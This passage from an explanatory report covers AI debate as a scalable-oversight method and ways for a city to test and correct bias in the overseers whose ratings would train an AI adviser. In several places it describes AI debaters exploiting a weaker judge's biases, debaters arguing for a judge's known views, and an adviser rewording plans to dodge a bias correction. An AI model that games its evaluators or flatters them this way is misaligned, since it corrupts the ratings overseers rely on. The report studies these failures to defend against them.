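Other participants discussed the question in small groups after reading the debate. Their accuracy did not change significantly (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after), but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When a person discussed the question with two AI models instead, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change either.

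Discussion seemed to help the British aid economists, but one partner could demonstrate the answer to the other, and they had not already read the best arguments for both sides. Members of an elder care panel should therefore vote separately after a debate, and discuss the question before voting only when one of them can show the others a calculation.

Panels of AI judges also had a problem with conformity. In three-member panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, judges who disagreed with the majority gave up their answer 26% of the time when it was right, but only 18% of the time when it was wrong. Making the panel agree on a verdict lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%. Adding more copies didn't help significantly. In seven-member panels of models from several developers, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Those judges also had different demographic personas, so the mixture of models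 may not explain the whole improvement.

### Why AI judges gain less than people

The same study tested AI judges on the questions it gave to people. Some judged without special instructions, and others were told to hold either the true or the false general belief. The table shows how often four of these AI judges were right before and after a debate.

| AI judge | No assigned belief | Assigned a false belief |
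|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% → 79% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% → 90% | 17% → 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% → 91% | 4% → 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% → 96% | 6% → 8% |

Without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 changed significantly, and it improved. With a false belief, GPT-5.2 became more wrong, while Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself in a fifth of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 also became more wrong, but the change could be due to chance. Among the small open models, Gemma-3-4B did worst, falling from 72% to 48% even without an assigned belief.

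An assigned belief is a poor imitation of a real one. The model was told to answer from a certain perspective, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that repeats the false belief may be following the first instruction rather than reasoning badly about the evidence.

In the COVID-19 experiment, Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas that copied their human judges' backgrounds and beliefs. After a debate, the AI judges with personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. But after a debate, GPT-4o agreed with the matching person's verdict no more often with a persona (66%) than without one (68%).

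What the judge already knows partly explains these mixed results. In earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that without such an advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting an AI judge answer directly. The debaters in the COVID-19 experiment had reference sources to cite, and the people who read about supersonic aircraft knew little about the subject. The AI judges in the newer study had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they could learn little from a debate and might be confused by it.

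The gap in ability between the judge and the debaters seems to matter too. Kenton's team found that debate could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found a benefit only where the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. The poor results for Gemma fit this pattern, since a very weak judge may not be able to follow the argument. The results for people fit less well, because they presumably knew far less than Claude Opus 4.5 and still improved. None of these experiments varied ability while keeping everything else the same.

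The format may matter most for weak judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a method in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step. For one pair of advisers, the weakest AI judge did 6.3% better with the collaborative method, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% better with debate. Apparently, a strong judge can learn from the conflict itself, while a weak one finds an agreed answer easier to check. But two advisers with the same bias could agree on the wrong answer, and the judge would hear no objection.

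For the elder-care plans, the evidence best supports using debate to help people with questions about documents they have not had time to read. Before using an AI judge in debates, the city should test that model on questions with known answers, since even well-known models changed in opposite directions.

### Winning by other means than truth

A debater can also win by appealing to a weakness in the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI-written debates about four detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, using the same evidence. The researchers then had either the correct or the incorrect side's arguments rewritten in one of four styles, which they called anchoring, verbosity, fallacy and jargon. These styles exploit people's tendency to rely on first impressions,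 trust long answers, overlook faulty reasoning and defer to technical language.

Each of 369 people judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was telling the truth. The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone. The experiment therefore shows an effect of the four styles combined, but not which style had the largest effect.

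The researchers also selected the debates for their influence on AI judges. Six AI models judged each rewritten debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. The 8.6-point figure is therefore a poor guide to ordinary debates, but training would also select arguments that influence the judge, over many more attempts.

Liu and colleagues did not train any debaters, so they could not show that models learn these styles by themselves. Carro and colleagues describe two training experiments with mixed results. In one, training debaters with a weaker AI judge made answers to math problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate training led to less exploitation than the usual training on an AI judge's ratings.

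Recognising the style may offer some protection. People who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But participants identified the side after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence, rather than by motive or opportunity, were right more often (77% against 46%). It may therefore help to ask overseers to name the figure that decided their verdict, although nobody has tested whether asking improves verdicts.

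Speaking order may also affect the outcome. Liu and colleagues' participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story used only one order, and the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier to judge than the other two. In a different experiment, an AI judge favoured the second speaker in sequential debates, where that speaker has the last word. The city can avoid both problems by having the debaters write at the same time and showing half of the overseers the arguments in reverse order.

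Some of the researchers behind the 507-person study ran that experiment. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether a debater argues better for what it believes. They used 145 questions with no agreed answer, including moral dilemmas such as whether to break the law to keep a promise. To establish a model's belief, they asked it each question several times in different words and kept only the questions it answered consistently. Four models then argued both for and against their own views, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

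All four models won more often when they defended their own view. This partly supports the hope behind debate, since arguing for something one doesn't believe resembles lying. But when another AI model compared individual arguments without seeing the debates, it rated arguments against the debater's own view as clearer and more relevant.

The judge's own opinions may explain the wins. In simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing and whichever side each defended. Language models often share opinions, so a debater defending its own view may often have been arguing for what the judge already believed. If the city asked an AI judge to hear a debate on a value question in elder care, such as how much accountability to voters is worth, the city might mostly learn the judge's view.

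When the researchers let the debaters choose sides and described a judge who disagreed with them, the debaters often argued for the judge's view instead of their own. The city should therefore assign the sides and tell the debaters nothing about the overseers' opinions. Otherwise, both debaters may argue for city services.

### The experiment that would test attachment to the means

Most of these studies test factual beliefs with known answers. A person who learns that supersonic aircraft exist loses nothing by admitting it, whereas an overseer attached to city services wants a particular plan to win. Carro and colleagues left out politically divisive topics because many have no agreed answer against which to measure accuracy. The 2025 study did use value questions, but it used an AI judge, did not measure accuracy, and did not test whether a judge's preference for one answer distorted its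 reading of results.

Debate could weaken or strengthen the overseer's attachment to a conclusion. The opposing debater may refute every justification the overseer has, and people left without one often give up the conclusion they wanted, as Kunda argued. But the debater on the overseer's side has the job of supplying new justifications, and is likely to be better at it than the overseer.

An experiment on debate could study this with tasks like the Danish tables, which combined a politically charged label with an answer that anyone could calculate.

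1. Several weeks beforehand, the researchers ask people whether they want public or private elder care. They ask separately which they expect to work better, so that they can tell attachment from prior belief.
2. They write reports on two fictitious providers, with one clear goal and one provider that does better on it.
3. They print each report in two versions that exchange the words "city" and "contractor" and change nothing else.
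4. They randomly assign each person to read the report alone, with a debate, or with a single adviser that chooses its own answer.
5. The AI systems' arguments also stay the same in both versions, apart from the exchanged words.
6. Each person says which provider did better and how confident they are.

The researchers should then compare how often supporters of city services are right when the city did better with how often they are right when the contractor did better. The first row of the table below uses the accuracy of Danish councillors who judged elder care without having to give reasons. The other two rows are invented.

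| What supporters of city services read | Right when the city did better | Right when the contractor did better | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report alone | 92% | 57% | 74.5% | 35 points |
| Report and debate, first possible result | 99% | 69% | 84% | 30 points |
| Report and debate, second possible result | 88% | 80% | 84% | 8 points |

Both possible results raise average accuracy by the same amount, so readers of a study that reported only average accuracy could not tell which had occurred. In the first, the overseers still favour the city plan nearly as much as before, and an adviser trained on their verdicts would still learn to propose city services. In the second, most of that incentive is gone.

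Measuring the gap takes more people than measuring the average. If each person judged one case, the researchers would need about 900 strong supporters of city services to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the gap from 35 points with the report alone to 20 with the report and a debate. In the 2026 study, the group that read a debate and answered the same question had 92 people.

In a second part of the experiment, each provider would do better on one of two goals, health and independence, and people would decide how much weight to give each goal after the debate. A debate might give someone a good reason to change a weight. But if supporters of city services gave independence more weight only in the version where the city did better on it, they would be using the debate as a new excuse for the plan they already preferred.

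## Testing an overseer for bias

A city can test its current overseers with the same label exchange that could test debate. In a swap test, overseers judge the same evidence with the labels exchanged or removed, and the city checks whether their verdicts depend on the evidence or the labels. The Danish experiments were swap tests of councillors in general, but a city about to train an adviser on its own overseers' ratings needs to know whether those particular overseers, or the AI model that rates for them, are biased.

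### Running a swap test

1. Several weeks ahead, survey the overseers on a range of local questions. Include whether they want public or private elder care and, as a separate question, which they expect to work better.
2. Collect about twenty old elder-care proposals from other towns and remove everything that reveals the provider.
3. Make three versions of each, which say "the city service", "the contractor" or "the provider" and are otherwise identical.
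4. Draw lots to decide which version each overseer sees. Nobody reads the same proposal twice, and everyone gets each label about equally often.
5. Mix the test proposals into the overseers' ordinary work over several weeks.
6. Compare the ratings that the same text received under different labels.
7. Tell the overseers afterwards, and keep the test ratings out of the adviser's training data.

The version that doesn't identify the provider shows whether overseers favor the city or penalize the contractor. Suppose the same plans average 82 points as the city's, 73 as the contractor's and 74 as "the provider's". The overseers are then adding 8 points for the city and deducting only 1 from the contractor. A charity that bid for the work would probably be at nearly the same disadvantage as the contractor, even if the overseers had nothing against charities.

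If overseers normally choose between two plans, the city swaps the labels within each pair. Suppose plan K is really 3 points better than plan M, and the city's name adds 10 points. K leads by 13 points when it carries the city's name and trails by 7 when M does. Half the difference between +13 and −7 is the bonus from the name, 10 points, and their average is the real difference between the plans, 3 points. The plans therefore don't have to be equally good for the test to work, as long as each carries each label equally often.

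An AI judge can rate all three versions in separate sessions. The developer should use the same instructions and settings as in training, repeat each rating several times, and rerun the test whenever the model or the instructions change.

### The regression

With ratings from many people, a regression can show whether the label's effect depends on what they wanted beforehand:

*rating = b₀ + b₁ × label + b₂ × attitude + b₃ × (label × attitude) + noise*

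The label is 1 for the city and 0 for the contractor. Attitude runs from −1, the strongest support for private provision, to 1, the strongest support for public provision. Suppose the results are b₀ = 74, b₁ = 1, b₂ = −4 and b₃ = 9.

| Overseer | Plan labelled "contractor" | Same plan labelled "city" | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly for private provision (−1) | 78 | 70 | −8 |
| Neutral (0) | 74 | 75 | +1 |
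| Strongly for public provision (1) | 70 | 80 | +10 |

- b₀ is the rating that a neutral overseer gives to a contractor's plan.
- b₁ is what the city's name adds for a neutral overseer.
- b₂ is how far a strong supporter of public provision differs from a neutral overseer when both rate a contractor's plan. It could reflect dislike of contractors or a strict marker.
- b₃, the interaction term, is how much more the city's name adds for the strong supporter than for the neutral overseer. A strict marker is strict under both labels, so strictness cannot explain it.

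The interaction between label and attitude can't reveal a bias that all the overseers share. If they all come from one department and support city services equally, their attitudes don't vary, so the whole bonus appears as an effect of the label. A test of a single AI judge likewise shows only the label's effect.

The survey's other question, about which provider people expect to do better, can have its own interaction term. If people's wishes predict the label's effect and their expectations don't, attachment is the more likely cause. The two answers will often be correlated, and a small test won't separate their effects.

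### How many overseers the test needs

Suppose the city wants an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level. Each overseer rates 20 plans, ten under each label, and the noise in one rating has a standard deviation of 12 points. Attitudes have a standard deviation of 0.6 on the scale above. People with the same attitude also differ in how much they favour the city, with a standard deviation of 4 points. After allowing for differences between the plans, the number of overseers is roughly:

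*N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (4² + 4 × 12² / 20) / (0.6² × 5²) = 7.84 × 44.8 / 9 ≈ 39*

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the bell curve, 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the 80% chance. Rounding up gives 40 people.

| Interaction to detect | Overseers needed, 20 plans each | Overseers needed, 40 plans each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 | 7 |
| 5 points | 40 | 27 |
| 2.5 points | 157 | 106 |

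Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Doubling the number of plans reduces the number of people needed by only about a third, because extra plans don't reduce the differences between people with the same attitude. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed for the smallest groups.

Few cities have 40 overseers, but a city with three can test each one separately for a label effect and leave out the interaction. Under the same assumptions, detecting a 10-point bonus in one overseer's ratings takes about 46 plans. That is a lot to read, but an overseer whose ratings will train an adviser may rate thousands of plans.

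### Separating skill from leaning

An overseer tested on which supplier did better can fail by misreading tables or by favouring one supplier. Signal detection theory gives a separate measure of each problem. A hit means naming the preferred supplier when it did better, and a false alarm means naming it when it did worse.

*d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)*

*c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]*

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Skill, d′, is 0 for an overseer who guesses, and it rises as the overseer gets better at telling the suppliers apart. Leaning, c, is 0 for an overseer who treats both suppliers alike and negative for one who favours the preferred supplier.

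In the Danish experiment on elder care, for example, the hit rate is the share of correct answers when the evidence suited people's views, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong answers when it didn't.

| Group | Hits | False alarms | Skill (d′) | Leaning (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors | 0.92 | 0.43 | 1.58 | −0.61 |
| Public | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.49 | −0.71 |
| Councillors who had to give reasons | 0.98 | 0.56 | 1.90 | −1.10 |
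| Public who had to give reasons | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.80 | −0.48 |

The councillors read the figures much better than the public but were almost as biased. The gap in accuracy was 51 points for the public and 35 for councillors, but much of that difference came from the public's poorer reading. If the public had been only as biased as the councillors, with their own reading skill unchanged, their gap would still have been 45 points. Having to give reasons slightly improved the councillors' reading skill and nearly doubled their bias.

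These figures are only an illustration, because the hits and false alarms are a statistical model's predictions for people at the ends of the scale. Each person judged only one table on elder care, so d′ and c can't be calculated for any individual. A city that collects 40 verdicts from one overseer can calculate both. If the overseer never makes one of the two mistakes, z becomes infinite, and the usual correction adds half a case to the count and one to the total.

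Newer evidence on whether skill reduces bias is also mixed. *Sorting fact from fiction* (2026) finds that people with higher cognitive ability are better at judging news, including news that contradicts their own positions. But on some topics, higher ability was associated with more motivated decisions.

### When leaning is reasonable

A negative c shows that an overseer names the preferred supplier on weaker evidence, but it doesn't show why, and there can be a good reason. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise the two standard experiments in this field. One varies whether a study's conclusion is welcome while keeping its methods the same, and the other varies whether a friendly or a hostile source endorses the same information. Researchers usually attribute any difference in people's reactions to motivation.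 But changing the conclusion or the source also changes other things, such as how plausible the claim seems given a person's prior beliefs. The experiments therefore violate excludability, the requirement that a treatment affect the result only through the cause under study.

A swap test also doesn't by itself separate bias from relevant knowledge. Changing "contractor" to "city" in a proposal changes which result the overseer wants, but it also changes what the overseer knows about that kind of provider.

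An overseer with no preference about the outcome may also distrust evidence against what it believes. Suppose half of all reports come from careful auditors, who are always right, and half from careless ones, who are right half the time. From long experience, an overseer believes there is a 70% chance that the city service is better than the contractor's. It should therefore expect a careful auditor to favour the contractor 30% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time. If a report favours the contractor, the probability that a careful auditor wrote it is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 38%. If it favours the city, the probability is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5), or 58%. The overseer has more trust in the report that agrees with its belief, which is correct under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence.

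Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, shows that the problem is a general one. In a common mathematical model of people who want both to be accurate and to reach a certain conclusion, everyone with such a wish has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent". This is an imaginary person who has no wish but starts from a different prior belief, and who ends up with the same beliefs whatever the evidence. A simple version of the model shows how this can happen:

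*log-odds of final belief = log-odds of prior belief + weight of the evidence + pull of the wish*

The log-odds of a belief is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that it is true and the probability that it is false. If the wish always adds the same amount to the log-odds, an observer who sees only how beliefs respond to evidence can't tell that amount from part of the prior belief.

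In signal detection theory, someone who uses a prior belief correctly will lean by an amount that depends on the belief and on their skill. The prior probability that would justify a given leaning is 1 / (1 + e^(d′ × c)). For the Danish councillors it is 73%, so their answers fit a strong wish with no prior opinion as well as they fit no wish and a prior belief that the preferred kind of supplier was 73% likely to be better. The public leaned slightly more, but the figure for them is only 59%, because people who read a table badly should rely more on what they already think.

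Little's argument implies that comparing how two groups respond to evidence can neither prove motivated reasoning nor rule it out. An overseer whose ratings fit Bayes' rule perfectly may still have formed the prior belief through years of wishful thinking.

For some tasks the city doesn't need to settle this. If it asks only which supplier has better results in a table, the overseer should ignore outside knowledge, and any leaning is a mistake. But a plan is never complete, so an overseer who rates one has to fill the gaps with prior beliefs. Removing every effect of the label would then remove some knowledge along with the bias.

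### Tests that prior beliefs cannot explain

*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2024) avoids the problem by using news from which people should learn nothing about its source. Thaler first asked Americans factual questions with numerical answers. For one question, participants were told that the murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million people before Barack Obama became president, and were asked for the rate at the end of his presidency. They had to give their median, the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low.

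Each participant then read that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess. The message came from either a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and the participant estimated how likely it was to have come from the accurate source. Someone who has honestly given a median considers "higher" and "lower" equally likely, so neither message is a reason to trust or distrust the source. This is like replacing 70% with 50% in the auditor example, which makes the two reports equally credible. Someone who wants the murder rate to be high, however, will trust "higher" more.

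Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 on an online platform, and 987 people passed the attention checks. Participants thought messages favouring their party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages against it, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The difference was significant on eight of nine political topics. Trust in messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. The regression included an interaction with partisanship, much like b₃, and implied a gap of about 4 points for people who felt almost the same about both parties and about 14 points for those who rated one party 0 and the other 100.

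People also trusted the false messages 6 points more than the true ones. Their guesses tended to be wrong in the direction of their wishes, and a false message pointed further in the direction of the error. For example, it told someone who had guessed too high that the answer was even higher.

Some participants may have misunderstood what a median is, but the result was similar among answers where the guess lay exactly halfway between the person's upper and lower bounds, where this mistake should matter little. Others may have wanted to make a political statement, but they could have done that in their first guess, and people who had a chance to revise their guess were more likely to follow the message when it favoured their party. A repeat of the experiment a year later confirmed the main results.

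A city could adapt this design for its overseers. The city asks each overseer for the median of their belief about, say, the share of a contractor's clients in another town who were satisfied. It then tells them that the audited figure is higher or lower than that median, and asks how likely the message is to be true. An overseer who trusts the message more when it is bad for contractors has a bias that prior belief doesn't explain. If overseers behaved like Thaler's participants, about 270 answers would give an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point gap, so 27 overseers could answer ten questions each.

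This test relies on a source that is either always right or always wrong, which real evidence doesn't come from. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, wanted a test that works with ordinary political information, so they used the fact that someone who follows Bayes' rule should reach the same belief whatever order the evidence arrives in. If a label distorts how people read the evidence that follows, it should have a larger effect when it comes first.

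In the first study, 1,500 Americans judged real ballot proposals. Everyone saw, in random order, which party's politicians supported a proposal and a reason for or against it. Support from a person's own party raised their willingness to vote for the proposal by about 12 points. The effect was no larger when people saw the party's support before the reason (the difference was −0.8 points, with a standard error of 0.9), so they may have treated that support as useful information, although many researchers would have called the effect motivated reasoning.

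In the second study, another 1,500 people were randomly assigned to write an argument for or against each of three proposals. The gap between the two sides was 7.1 points among people who learned their side after reading the evidence and 11.8 among those who learned it before. The 4.7-point increase (standard error 1.3) suggests that having a side to defend changed how people read the evidence. Part of the difference appeared while they were still reading, but a test of whether they better remembered facts that favored their side was inconclusive.

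The parties had no fixed positions on the proposals, so the first result may not apply to outsourcing, which councillors have argued about for years. Order can also matter for reasons unrelated to wishes, since people remember the beginning and end of a list best. A wish that affects only the prior belief would not produce an order effect, so a negative result doesn't show that an overseer is unbiased. The test is easy to run, though. The city prints the provider's name on the first page of some copies and the last page of others, and everyone knows the name before giving a score.

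A more direct approach is to change people's wish to defend a side. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, reports that scholars now mostly agree a successful test has to do this, and argues that nobody has yet done it cleanly. Assigning people a side comes close, and so does the Danish requirement to give reasons, because it was assigned at random. Among councillors, the prior belief needed to justify their leaning rose from 73% to 89% when they had to give reasons, while among the public it stayed at 59%. Given the random assignment, the councillors who had to give reasons can't have known much more about elder care beforehand than the other councillors. They may have drawn on more of what they knew, but a stronger wish to defend their side seems the simpler explanation.

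Another method is to state how reliable each piece of evidence is, so that the correct belief can be calculated. Suppose an overseer gives the contractor a 30% chance of being better, and an auditor who is right 80% of the time then says the contractor is better. The overseer should raise that estimate to 63%. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs with beliefs calculated in this way. More analytic thinkers came closer to the calculated beliefs, and the study found little evidence that analytic thinking increased political bias. A city should compare an overseer's errors on welcome and unwelcome news, since an overseer who changes their mind too little in both cases is cautious rather than biased.

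### How the test can mislead

The label may carry real information. If local contractors miss 9% of visits and city staff miss 4%, an overseer can reasonably mark down a contractor's plan that doesn't mention missed visits. The city can check for this by adding "the provider completed 93% of planned visits" to every version of half the plans. In those plans, the label effect should shrink if it came from this inference and persist if it came from attachment. The city can also compare earlier plans with their results. If city services did 3 points better than their plans suggested and contractors did not, then 3 of the 10 points reflect knowledge.

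Overseers may notice the test and behave better than usual. Councillors who receive two near-identical plans in one afternoon will guess the reason, as some participants may have done in the repeated experiment on hiring a police chief. The city should ask them afterwards what they thought the exercise was for. If the label had less effect on those who guessed correctly, the overall result probably understates the bias. An AI judge may also recognise an artificial case, so real proposals work better than invented ones.

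A label may also not fit the rest of a proposal. A plan that says "city service" but budgets for a dividend will puzzle readers, who may mark it down as confused. Swapping the labels cancels differences in quality between two plans, but not the effect of a label that makes no sense in one of them. Before the test, a few outsiders should read the unlabelled versions, guess the provider and say whether either label would seem odd.

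The plans also shouldn't be too easy to judge, because a bias won't show when overseers agree on an obvious winner. Researchers have long expected people to resist unwelcome evidence more when it is ambiguous, and *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* varies the strength of its evidence to test this. A swap test should likewise include both clear results and close ones.

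### From the result to a remedy

| What the test finds | Likely cause | What the city should do |
|---|---|---|
| Low d′, c near zero | Difficulty reading the figures | Calculate percentages for the overseer, or choose someone more skilled |
| High d′, c well below zero | Leaning, from attachment or prior belief | Hide the provider until the scores are final |
| The label matters less when plans report the provider's record | Reasonable inference | Put the record in every plan |
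| The label matters more on the first page than on the last | Distorted reading | Reveal the provider only after scoring, and don't ask overseers to defend a side |
| More trust in welcome messages than in unwelcome ones about the overseer's own median | Motivated reasoning | Give the forecasts and the reading of results to someone else |
| A steady bonus that the overseer openly defends | Possibly a value | Ask the council whether to declare it as a goal with a weight |
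| A steady bonus, and labels that nobody can hide | Attachment or prior belief | Adjust the ratings by the measured bonus |
| No effect, with a narrow margin of error | Little or no bias towards this label | Use the ratings, and repeat the test later |

The city should decide before the test how large an effect would matter. A bonus of 2 points may be too small to change which plan wins, but an adviser trained on thousands of ratings could still learn to exploit it. The margin of error matters as much as the estimate. If the label adds 4 points on average but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to 11, the city can't yet tell whether the overseer is biased, and it needs more ratings before it trains anything on them.

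## Correcting for the bias that remains

Some bias will remain despite every safeguard. For example, everyone at the town hall may know which firm bid for the elder-care contract, and the city may have no other overseers. But if a swap test has measured how many points the city's name adds to a rating, someone can subtract those points.

### Subtracting the measured bonus

Suppose a swap test with 46 ratings, 23 under each label, shows that the city's name adds 10 points to a plan's rating. Subtracting those points lowers the city's plan from 84 to 74, which puts it 6 points behind the contractor's plan at 80.

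The 10-point bonus is only an estimate. If the noise in one rating has a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of the bonus is 12 × √(1/23 + 1/23), or 3.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to 17. The contractor deserves to win only if the true bonus is above 4, the gap between the original ratings, and a small part of the interval lies below that. With 62 test ratings and the same estimate, the whole interval would lie above 4.

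The ratings of the two plans are also noisy. The table assumes that all the overseers have the same bonus, and that the city had no earlier reason to expect either plan to be better.

| Ratings per plan | Standard error of the 6-point lead | Chance that the contractor's plan is really better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3 | 64% |
| 25 | 4.9 | 89% |
| 100 | 3.9 | 94% |
| Unlimited | 3.5 | 95% |

Without the correction, the wrong plan was almost certain to win after a hundred ratings of each, so subtracting even a rough estimate of the bias helps a great deal. Beyond about a hundred ratings, the city gains more from extending the swap test than from rating the two plans again.

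A precise estimate of the average bonus can still give an unsafe ranking if the bonus varies between plans. Suppose the city's name adds 15 points to plans for nursing and 5 to plans for meals, and the swap test mixed the two equally. Subtracting the average of 10 leaves city nursing 5 points too high and city meals 5 points too low. An adviser trained on the corrected ratings would learn to propose city nurses and private caterers, regardless of which worked best. The city can check for this by testing each type of service separately, which takes more ratings.

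The top of the scale causes a similar error. A city plan worth 95 can gain only 5 points before it reaches 100, so subtracting 10 would leave it at 90. Subtracting 10 is also too much if part of the bonus reflects knowledge. If 3 of the 10 points do, the correction should be only 7, and the contractor's lead shrinks to 3.

Overseers and advisers can also adapt to the correction. An overseer who learns that the clerk takes 10 points off every city plan can add 20. If the developer's software finds city plans by searching for the word "city", the adviser may learn to write "the town hall's own team" instead and keep the bonus. So the clerk should use the list of bidders to identify which plans to correct, and the city should repeat the swap test after each round of training.

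### Why ratings cannot separate value from error

Subtracting the bonus is right only if the bonus is an error rather than a value the city accepts. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observed behaviour can show which it is.

One model divides a person into a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores how good each action is in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the person's skill and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour. Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every possible situation could not work out the reward function, because any reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces that behaviour.

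The elder-care ratings show the problem without such a strange planner. All three explanations below predict a rating of 84 for the city plan and 80 for the contractor's.

| Explanation of the 84 | What the city plan is worth to the overseer | Right correction | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values municipal provision at 10 points | 84 | None | City |
| Overrates municipal results by 10 points | 74 | Subtract 10 | Contractor |
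| Dislikes municipal provision by 10 points, but overrates its results by 20 | 64 | Subtract 20 | Contractor |

The ratings fix only a sum:

*value + error = 10*

Collecting more ratings makes the estimate of the 10 more precise but never shows how to divide it. Little's result about wishes and prior beliefs was narrower, since it concerned two explanations of what a person believes, whereas the question here is whether there is anything to correct.

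An adviser can't get around this by choosing cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the adviser does, its regret (how far its course of action falls short of the best one) is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that fits the overseer's behaviour.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that the rule favours absurd ones:

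- The overseer wants nothing, and simply gives these ratings.
- The overseer wants only to give exactly these ratings, and succeeds perfectly.
- The overseer wants to avoid giving exactly these ratings, and fails every time.

Any explanation has to reproduce the ratings, so its program can't be much shorter than a description of the ratings. These three explanations add almost nothing to that description. A sensible explanation also has to record which biases the overseer has and how strong they are, which makes it longer.

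Every sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, which reverses both the overseer's goal and their skill at reaching it. Suppose the overseer wants healthy residents and is fairly good at choosing plans that help them. The ratings fit equally well with an overseer who wants sick residents and is correspondingly bad at choosing plans that make them sick. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help to choose between the two. It doesn't help to choose between the first two rows of the table either, because each row adds one number to the same formula.

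The proof holds only for a reasonable programming language, since a language built for the purpose could give the sensible explanation the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones. Neither limit helps the city much, because the mirror-image explanation remains.

People recognise one another's mistakes and often agree about them. When a friend misses a train, nobody concludes that the friend wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must share assumptions about what others want and how sensibly they act, and can't have learned them from behaviour alone. The two researchers call these normative assumptions, and think a few simple ones may be enough. A city therefore has to choose its assumptions, but it can at least do so openly.

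### Evidence from outside the ratings

Three kinds of evidence can help to divide the 10 points. Each one works only under an assumption that the ratings can't confirm.

| Evidence | What the city does with it | What the city has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Goals committed to in advance | Treats any bonus that the record doesn't mention as error | The record lists everything the city values |
| Blind scores | Compares forecasts for the same plan with and without the provider's name | Overseers forecast what they expect, not what they support |
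| Direct questions | Asks how many points of health and independence public provision is worth | Overseers know what they value and say so |

The first assumption can fail even in a careful city, as it did when a proposal put cameras in residents' refrigerators and nobody had listed privacy. But the council can make this assumption true by decision, which it can't do with the others. If it announces that undeclared preferences about providers will not count, the 10 points are an error in the city's ratings, even if they reflect a real preference of the overseer's.

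If an overseer's overall rating drops by 10 points when the provider's name is hidden, the drop shows that the name affected the rating, but not why. An honest supporter of public provision would lower their rating by the same amount, because they could no longer tell whether the provider was public. The city should therefore compare the overseer's forecasts of results with and without the name, since a preference for public provision should not change those forecasts.

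Suppose the overseer forecasts health and independence for the city plan with and without the name, and the city uses its recorded weights to convert each forecast into points. If the name raises the forecast by 6 points, then 6 of the 10 points come from either a distorted prediction or real knowledge, and the city can check for knowledge against past results. The other 4 may reflect a value. If the council accepts that value as a goal, the city plan is worth 78 points and still loses by 2.

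Direct questions are easy to ask, but people's answers shift. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment in which people disagreed about which choice in a puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of the questions can change what people say they value. An overseer should therefore answer before any plan arrives, and the city could put the questions to different overseers in different orders.

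These assumptions can fail separately, so agreement between the three kinds of evidence is better support than a strong result from one. If the record doesn't mention public provision as a goal, the forecasts move by the full 10 points, and the overseer says that public provision has no value in itself, the city can subtract the bonus with some confidence.

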